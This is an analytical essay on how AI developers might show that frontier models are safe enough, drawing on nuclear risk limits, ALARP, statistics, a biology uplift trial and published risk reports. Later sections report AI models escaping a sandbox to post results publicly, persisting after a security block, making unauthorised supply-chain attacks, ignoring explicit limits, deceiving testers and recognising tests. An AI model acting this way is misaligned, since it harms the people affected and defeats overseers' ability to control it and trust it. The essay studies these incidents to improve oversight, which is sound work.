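Expert opinion has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that assessing the worst case for open-weight models requires analysing them under malicious fine-tuning, though it remains unclear how to do so rigorously. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat worst-case tests as a necessary step before publishing weights, but their recommendation doesn't show how many developers now run them.

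### Why ability is not a forecast of harm

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only one part of the risk. For harm to occur, someone must also want to cause it, obtain and alter the model, succeed at the steps the model cannot do, and avoid being stopped. An attacker who would have succeeded without the model adds nothing to the marginal risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these other factors matter. Suppose 20 groups a year want to carry out a certain attack, and one in ten has the skill to alter the model and try, which makes two attempts a year. If the model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, it adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one extra attack every 25 years. If only two groups a year want to carry out the attack, the model adds one every 250 years, even though its test score would be the same.

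The tests also differ from real attacks. Most of the biology tests in OpenAI's study contained harmless questions about skills an attacker might need. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-funded group could make that many attempts in private, but hundreds of failures on a hospital's live network would probably attract attention.

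The skill needed to alter a model offers less protection than it may seem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can publish an altered model for people with no special skill to download. In the example above, publication could raise the number of attempts from two a year to 20. If the less skilled groups had the same chance of success, the added attacks could rise from one every 25 years to one every two and a half.

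A low score on a capability test supports a firmer conclusion than a high one. If a model can't complete an essential step even after a capable team has tried to train it to, most attackers probably can't use it for that step either, however many there are. The developer can then make an inability argument without estimating anyone's intentions. After a high score, the developer needs evidence about attackers, safeguards and the other obstacles before it can say how much harm to expect.

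## How much risk is acceptable and how much evidence would show it

An estimate of how much harm a model may cause can show that the model is safe enough only once somebody has decided how much harm is acceptable. Britain's nuclear industry has used explicit figures for this since at least 1992, and the target that Buhl and colleagues sketched for the chat model closely resembles one of them. Showing that a system meets such a figure is much harder than writing the figure down.

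### What the British nuclear limits apply to

The best-known limits apply to a member of the public's yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Both figures appear in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 and the lower limit is the same.

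These are limits on the risk to one person. For people outside a site, ONR usually considers a hypothetical person with the highest exposure, such as someone living on its boundary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the limits for the public "per plant-year", which makes them sound like limits on the total harm from a plant. ONR's text doesn't support that reading, and ONR has a separate measure for accidents that kill many people.

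A risk between the two limits is tolerable. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) says people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust somebody to control it and reduce it further where possible, whereas they accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. Most nuclear activities fall in the tolerable range, so an operator that meets the 1 in 10,000 limit usually still has a lot to justify.

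The limits guide inspectors. Most have no legal force, though some limits on radiation doses do. An operator may run a plant above the upper limit for a while if no practicable measure would reduce the risk soon and the operator has a clear plan to reduce it later. ONR allows this partly because switching off an old store of radioactive material doesn't make it safe. That reason wouldn't apply to a developer that runs a model on its own servers, because the developer could switch the model off.

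The figures are also a political choice. In the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a taskforce argued that ministers should define tolerable risk rather than leave it to individual regulators, whose culture it considered too conservative. The government has since promised an expert panel on how to interpret the framework, according to the statement in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). ONR (2026) intends to update its risk framework once the panel reports. Its draft keeps the limits on deaths but renames the lower ones "regulatory focus levels", because they mark the point where inspectors should stop pressing for improvements and are not targets for operators.

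HSE has also said that it does not apply exactly the same limits to every industry, since some risks are arguably easier to accept than others. An AI regulator would therefore have to decide how readily people accept risks from AI, and could use the nuclear figures only as a starting point.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when those risks are already below a limit. Engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats as the same test. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in a case against the National Coal Board. An employer may leave out a safeguard only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

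The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate. ONR starts from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which suggested a factor of ten for high risks. Suppose a better filter for medicine questions would prevent one death every two years, and a regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The filter's benefit is then worth £1 million a year. At a factor of ten, the developer would have to install it unless it cost more than about £10 million a year. The developer could not refuse just because it was short of money.

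One advantage of ALARP for AI is that a developer doesn't need to know the exact risk to ask what more it could do. ONR expects the answer to begin with relevant good practice, meaning standards the regulator already recognises as satisfying the law. Frontier AI has few such standards, but competitors' promises give some idea of what is practicable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older industries. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the leading practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

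A company will struggle to call a measure impracticable when a competitor has already committed to it. The scores reflect written commitments, though, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk, because a developer might take every practicable precaution and still have a model that is too dangerous to release.

### Lower frequencies for larger accidents

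Limits on the risk to one person barely account for disasters, so ONR also sets limits on the total risk of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The upper limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower one is 1 in 10 million. ONR also sets stricter limits on accidents that cause larger radiation doses. The risk becomes unacceptable if accidents that give somebody off the site a dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts happen more than once in ten years. For doses above 1,000 millisieverts, the limit is once in 10,000 years.

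Engineers often draw such limits as an F–N curve, which shows the highest tolerable frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. The slope determines how much stricter the limit becomes as accidents get larger. ONR gives no figure for 1,000 deaths, but extending its limits for 100 deaths gives these results:

| Accidents covered | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
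| 100 or more deaths (ONR's figures) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more, if the limit falls tenfold | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 100 million a year |
| 1,000 or more, if the limit falls a hundredfold | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

If the acceptable frequency of accidents falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as ten that kill 100 each. If it falls faster than that, the single large accident counts as worse, perhaps because it would overwhelm hospitals or leave a region uninhabitable.

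Buhl and colleagues set their target at 1 in 10 million a year for events with 1,000 or more deaths. That is in the middle of the tolerable range on the gentler curve and at the upper limit on the steeper one, so the target is fairly ordinary by nuclear standards. But ONR's figures apply to a whole site, while the target applies to one AI system. If 100 systems each just met it, their combined risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year.

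### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and marginal risk

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds would make companies act on their own estimates and stop them from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result. Companies would also remain free to adopt better safeguards as they appear. The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate, and an outsider may be unable to show that the estimate is wrong.

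Capability thresholds avoid much of this difficulty, because a company can test a model's abilities. But the same ability can pose very different levels of risk, depending on who has access and how well the safeguards work. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities and safeguards would keep the risk at that level, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to determine which safety measures are adequate.

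Most developers seem to have skipped the early steps of this procedure. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A reader could tell which ability would trigger extra safeguards, but not what level of risk the company was trying to stay below.

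Some criteria cover only marginal risk, which is reasonable because holding back a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline can move. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. Small increases can then add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned about open-weight releases, without any company breaking its own rule. A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's choice of the tools available in 2021, prevents this but becomes more artificial every year. A reviewer could notice the increases adding up if the safety case stated the total risk as well as the marginal risk.

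### Thirty million years without a catastrophe

Buhl and colleagues elsewhere describe catastrophic risk in terms of tens of thousands of deaths, so they evidently weren't committed to the figure of 1,000. But their target is precise enough to calculate how much evidence a developer would need to show that a model meets it.

The most direct evidence would be a long record without any such event. Let p be the probability of an event in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through n of them without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound, look for the value of p that would make such a clean record happen only 5 per cent of the time:

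(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 3 per cent, close to the exact figure of 2.95 per cent.

For the target, one trial is one system in use for one year. The bound must be 1 in 10 million or less, so n must be at least 30 million system-years, or about 47 million if a single event occurs. Ten years without a catastrophe, which is longer than the chat model is likely to stay in use, would only rule out a risk above about 26 per cent a year.

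Having many users doesn't speed this up. A million people using the chat model for a year still count as one system-year, because the target covers everything the system does and one flaw in the shared weights or safeguards affects all of them. The years also aren't really comparable, since the developer keeps updating the model and attackers keep learning.

### What software engineers found in 1993

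Computer scientists faced this problem earlier in aviation. Koessler and colleagues report that American guidance limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argues that it is infeasible to show that software is that reliable. By the rule of three, the demonstration would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on 1,000 computers running in parallel.

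Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which use the faults found so far to predict how reliable a program will become as programmers fix them. These models still required an impossible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They imagined an observer with no useful opinion about a program before it runs. If the program then runs for t hours without failing, the observer should put the probability that it runs another s hours without failing at t/(t + s). Somebody who knew only that the chat model had gone five years without a catastrophe should give it an even chance of going another five, and a one-in-three chance of going another ten.

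Engineers usually know more than this imaginary observer, including how carefully a team wrote the program and how its parts behave. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding such evidence to test results would raise the reliability that anyone could demonstrate, but not by enough. They believed that no method existed for validating such extreme reliability in complex software.

Neither paper shows that the software is dangerous. A program can meet a safety target even if nobody can show that it does, and modern airliners depend on software and have a good safety record. But a regulator who required statistical evidence from operating experience that a model meets a target of 1 in 10 million a year would in effect ban every frontier model, including the safe ones.

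### Splitting the path to harm into steps

Nuclear operators estimate how often an accident would occur by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other safety equipment, rather than by running a reactor for ten million years before opening it. This method is called probabilistic safety analysis. An AI developer can estimate the likelihood of a credible worst case in the same way. The following steps illustrate this with invented numbers for an attack that would kill 1,000 or more people.

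| Step | Estimate | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a serious attempt | 10 times a year | Police and intelligence records |
| The model could supply the ability they lack | 0.1 | Tests of people with and without the model |
| The safeguards fail to stop them | 0.01 | Attacks by red-teamers |
| The attacker then succeeds | 0.01 | Past attacks and expert judgement |

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The model misses the target by a factor of 1,000.

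The developer could collect much of this evidence in months. By the rule of three, 300 realistic attacks without a breach would show that the safeguards fail no more than about 1 time in 100. The safeguards would need to be considerably better than that to have a good chance of passing. If they failed 1 time in 100, they would withstand all 300 attacks only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent if they failed 1 time in 1,000.

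The calculation also shows the developer what would have to change. The developer can do little about the number of attempts. But if the chance that the model supplies the ability fell to 0.01, and the last two figures fell to 0.001 each, the result would be exactly 1 in 10 million. The developer could test the safeguards at that level with 3,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can run 3,000 trials of the final step, because it ends in mass death. Lowering its probability would also depend more on police and public health agencies than on the developer, so that figure would probably remain the weakest.

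Combining upper bounds also lowers confidence. If the developer has a separate 95 per cent bound for each of the three probabilities, its confidence that all three hold at once may be as low as 85 per cent.

A more basic objection to numerical targets comes from nuclear security, where ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for deliberate attacks because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences. It relies instead on the government's assessment of threats, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, and what an attack could do. Attack rates can also change in a way that pump failure rates do not, since ten attempts a year could become 50 after one attacker succeeds. The nuclear industry therefore offers a precedent for numerical targets for accidents, but not for the misuse that AI developers worry about most.

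The developer can partly avoid this problem by assuming, as Clymer and colleagues do, that somebody will try, and setting a criterion for the remaining steps. In the example, each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, although that figure still depends on the attackers' skill.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. A developer that tests each step separately, on different people, will usually get average probabilities instead.

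Suppose 1 attacker in 100 is an expert who always gets past the safeguards and always completes the attack, while the other 99 would fail at both. On average, the safeguards fail 1 time in 100 and attackers succeed 1 time in 100, as in the table. But everyone who gets past the safeguards is an expert, so the probability of the final step is 1, not 0.01. The risk is then 10 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times the original estimate. Dependence can also reduce the risk, because such an expert may already have the ability the model would supply.

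Safeguards can also fail together. If the monitor is a copy of the chat model, a prompt that gets past one may get past the other. ONR asks nuclear operators for several independent barriers so that if one fails, the next still works, but independence is difficult to demonstrate. Two independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would both fail 1 time in a million. To confirm this by testing them as a pair, the developer would need to run three million attacks without a joint failure, which would remove most of the advantage of splitting the path into separately tested steps.

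Butler and Finelli made the same objection to computers that run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote on the result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach in an experiment published in 1986, using 27 versions written by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers apparently found the same parts of the problem difficult, and different AI safeguards may be weak against the same attacks.

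Attempts made at different times affect each other too. Once somebody publishes a method for getting past the safeguards, everyone can use it until the developer fixes it. If one such method works for a month, and attempts are spread evenly over the year, the safeguards fail in at least 8 per cent of attempts, however well they did in earlier tests. ONR's draft warns operators not to justify a short period of high risk just by averaging it over a longer one. A yearly target for AI could hide a month of high risk in the same way.

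### Confidence in the whole argument

The table describes only one path to harm. If there were 20 separate paths, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million, the total risk would be 1 in 500,000. The developer may also have missed a path or made a mistake that its figures don't reflect.

Suppose a safety case concludes that the risk is 1 in 10 million a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000 a year, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Even if reviewers were 99.99 per cent sure that the argument was sound, the overall risk would still be about twice the original 1 in 10 million. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a long argument about a new technology.

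In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined an inability argument about cyber misuse using Assurance 2.0, a method in which the writers of a safety case search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt its claims. They found confidence hard to quantify, but thought that trying to do so could improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they used language models in place of the experts in a Delphi exercise, where panel members give estimates, see each other's reasoning and then revise. They also proposed a way to choose which defeaters to investigate first.

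Reproducible estimates can still be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a panel of them may miss the same problems, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience. Ranking the defeaters seems more useful, because a developer can act on the ranking even without trusting the estimates.

Because any one argument may be unsound, ONR expects a safety case to contain several independent and diverse arguments. The chat model's developer could argue both that the model can't help with an attack and that the safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use it for one. If each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and the possible errors are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. But if both rely on the same list of attack methods, a single omission from that list could make both unsound.

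More recent work has not produced an agreed method. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that frontier AI still lacked a stable scientific consensus and that researchers had made only limited use of established methods of risk analysis. They noted some exceptions, such as methods that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from nuclear power and aviation. Until such methods have a better record, it makes sense to let risk estimates inform a release decision without determining it, as Koessler and colleagues advise. A developer could report that the risk is probably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million a year, and say which steps in the estimate it has tested and which it has guessed. That would be more useful to a reviewer than a claim to have met the target.

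### Harms that are frequent enough to count

A harm is much easier to measure when it is common. If pharmacists check 3,000 of the chat model's answers about medicines and find 30 dangerous doses, the estimated error rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. If they find none, the rate is probably no higher than 1 in 1,000. Both results hold only if the questions were a fair sample of what users ask.

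The developer still has to estimate how much harm the wrong answers cause. Suppose a typical user asks ten of these questions a year and 1 per cent of the answers are dangerous. One user in ten who gets a dangerous answer acts on it without checking the packet, and 1 in 1,000 of those who act on it dies. The user's risk of death is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 a year. These probabilities may also depend on each other, because the people who don't check the packet may be the frailest. But the developer can compare its estimate with hospital records and reports of poisonings, and correct it if it is badly wrong.

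Under ONR's limits for individuals, a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death is tolerable if the developer has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. Across ten million such users, however, that risk means about 100 deaths a year. ONR's limit for 100 or more deaths doesn't apply, because it covers accidents at a nuclear site, not separate deaths in people's homes. A few thousand observations can establish the error rate, but somebody still has to decide whether the model's benefits to everyone else justify those deaths.

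## What evidence about AI models can establish

Pharmacists can count the chat model's wrong doses because the errors are fairly common and an expert can recognise them. For most steps on a path to catastrophe, a developer has to reason instead from tests of what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how it tends to behave. Developers have published a lot of this evidence since 2025. Some of it is good, but it often supports a narrower claim than a safety case needs.

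### Claims about ability, safeguards and behaviour

Clymer and colleagues expect that as models improve, inability arguments will give way to control arguments, which claim that safeguards will hold, and trustworthiness arguments, which claim that the model reliably behaves as intended. They think people may eventually have to defer to AI advisers on whether other AI systems are safe. Somebody would still have to show first that the advisers are trustworthy.

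| Claim about the chat model | What a good test shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It can't help anyone make a weapon | It fails tasks that resemble the real steps, even after extra training on them | Whether the tasks are good substitutes, and whether better tools would change the result |
| Its safeguards stop people who try | Skilled testers fail to get dangerous help in a known number of attempts | Attacks that the testers missed, and whether the safeguards are always running |
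| It doesn't tend to act harmfully | It behaves well in many realistic situations | Rare situations, longer tasks, and its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test |

A model's failure at a task after extra training remains the best evidence that it cannot do the task, although Clymer and colleagues note that this is strong evidence only about the approaches that the training examples covered. Success is harder to interpret. A model that answers written questions about laboratory work may or may not be useful to someone with no laboratory experience, and until recently the only public laboratory studies of this had ten participants or fewer.

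### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups: 76 used the internet alone, and 77 used the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, so the trial tested the models' usefulness and not their safeguards.

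For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts on tasks that represent stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

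Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, of whom 55.3 per cent succeeded. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group.

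The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the others.

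### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

"Uplift" is the improvement in people's performance from using a model. The trial found no significant uplift on its main measure, but in a safety case this would not establish that there was none. A significance test checks only whether chance alone could easily have produced the observed difference. Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect by chance.

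The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's.

Hong and colleagues planned for far more successes than they saw. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

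Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86 per cent that it provides at least some benefit. This is the trial's most useful estimate, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The analysis also assumes that other laboratory tasks would resemble these five.

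For a safety case, the upper end of the interval matters more than whether the result is statistically significant. A developer could decide before the trial how much uplift would be acceptable, then check whether the whole interval falls below that level. Medical researchers use a similar method to test whether a cheaper drug is at most a set amount worse than an established one. This trial would support the safety case if the limit were a threefold improvement, but not if it were 1.5-fold. The developer would also need to know the chance of success without the model, since doubling a 1-in-1,000 chance adds much less risk than doubling a 1-in-10 chance.

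The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and let people do the tasks separately, so a real novice would face more obstacles. But a real attacker might have some training, more than eight weeks and better software. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which is what OpenAI sought when it altered gpt-oss.

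The trial's result may not hold for newer models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and received GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. A later model that recommends the right DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles, and people are also getting better at using these tools. But if most novices fail because they lack manual skill, a better model may make little difference. Only another trial could show whether newer models help more, and trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the developers had moved on to newer models. A developer that wants such evidence for a release has to start collecting it early, or extrapolate from an older model and say how uncertain the extrapolation is.

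### Tests of safeguards

Red-teamers can test safeguards more quickly, but the rule of three's upper bound then applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers may put less effort into getting around the safeguards than users do collectively. Ten testers working full time for a month spend about 1,600 hours, while a million users trying for one minute each spend more than 16,000.

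The developer also has to know that the safeguard is working everywhere it should be. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led Anthropic to revise its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Laboratory tests can't reveal such a gap, however many attacks the classifier blocks. A safety case needs separate evidence from live use, such as the results of harmless test requests that staff regularly send through every route to the model.

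### Failures that appear only in use

Claims about behaviour are harder to test than claims about ability or safeguards, because the developer has to predict what the model will do in untested situations. Clymer and colleagues distinguish between rare inputs that make a model misbehave badly and a general difference between test conditions and real ones. Tests miss rare inputs mainly because they cover far fewer tasks than real use does. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, but a million real tasks will produce about 100 cases.

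OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example of a difference in conditions. OpenAI had trained an internal model to work on one problem for a very long time. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model did things that the existing evaluations hadn't caught. In one case it had instructions to report its results only on Slack, the staff messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website. In another it kept trying to obtain other systems' private answers after a security check had blocked it.

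Earlier models usually gave up when they met an obstacle, so OpenAI would have learned little about a more persistent model from a test that ended at that point. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, which a short test is unlikely to reveal. Its controls mostly judged one action at a time, although a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

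OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, in the several weeks that followed, saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

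The replay is fair evidence that OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about, but weak evidence about the next ones, because engineers designed the safeguards with the known incidents in mind. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored release. This makes sense as long as early failures are small and reversible. The public posting was small, but it wasn't really reversible, because other teams had already used the model's method by the time OpenAI withdrew the posting.

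### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Counting such remarks probably underestimates how often models recognise tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes significant recognition of tests that the model didn't always put into words.

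*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) quotes the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models change their behaviour when they can tell tests from real use. Recognising a test doesn't by itself prove that a model behaves better during it, because the model could recognise the test and still behave as it would in real use.

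Suppose the chat model is tested 1,000 times and behaves well every time. The rule of three would put its rate of harmful behaviour at no more than about 0.3 per cent. If the model recognised 900 of the tests and adjusted its behaviour to pass them, only the other 100 would count as evidence about ordinary use, and the bound would rise to about 3 per cent. The developer usually can't tell which tests the model recognised.

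Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra. In simulated networks, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

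The Institute ran the test with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, and it warned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may be more willing to attack them. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack real companies. It is still good evidence that the model sometimes ignored explicit limits, because those limits also applied in the simulation.

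### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Some developers now publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic began with a practice run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act against its intentions in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to an unredacted draft.

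Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and combined three claims. The first was that experience with earlier models and Anthropic's training of this one gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. The second was that an alignment assessment, a set of tests of the model's behaviour, had found no such goals. The third was that the model wasn't capable enough to undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The claim about behaviour therefore depends on the claim about inability. This is sensible for now, but the argument will get weaker as models become more reliable.

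METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the alignment assessment, whose results might be less reliable because the model could recognise tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. It was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

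That last piece of evidence isn't available before a release decision, and it provides little information about a model that would misbehave only in unusual circumstances.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered, among other risks, the possibility that models would automate research and so speed up dangerous technologies. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low because Opus 4.6 could not yet replace its entry-level AI researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the tests meant to measure this ability, so they could no longer show that the model lacked it. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

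METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, their answers wouldn't have shown that they thought the chance was very low, because they could have meant 1 per cent or 49 per cent.

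Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on them, but it noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. This would have missed anyone among the other 11 who misunderstood the question and answered too low.

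METR also had the more basic objection that AI could speed up research a great deal without completely replacing researchers, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Showing that full automation hasn't arrived doesn't rule out such a speedup.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating an important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A conclusion can be right even when the published argument for it is inadequate, but a regulator who saw only that argument could not have known whether Anthropic's conclusion was right.

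Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that a trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an outside review of the 186-page assessment but didn't. He thought it should ask next time, and METR's findings on the February survey support him.

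Reviewers who start from a developer's argument can find faults in it, but they may overlook risks the developer never mentioned. METR has also tried assessing the risk directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which cooperated.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had found deception and unauthorised actions by the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

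Withholding a model is easier to justify than releasing one. A few clear failures on important tests are enough to refute the claim that a model stays within its limits, whereas thousands of successes can't fully prove it. OpenAI didn't have to estimate how much harm its model would have caused to justify withholding it. The decision is still largely justified even if the model recognised the tests, since a model that misleads people during a test has still misled them.

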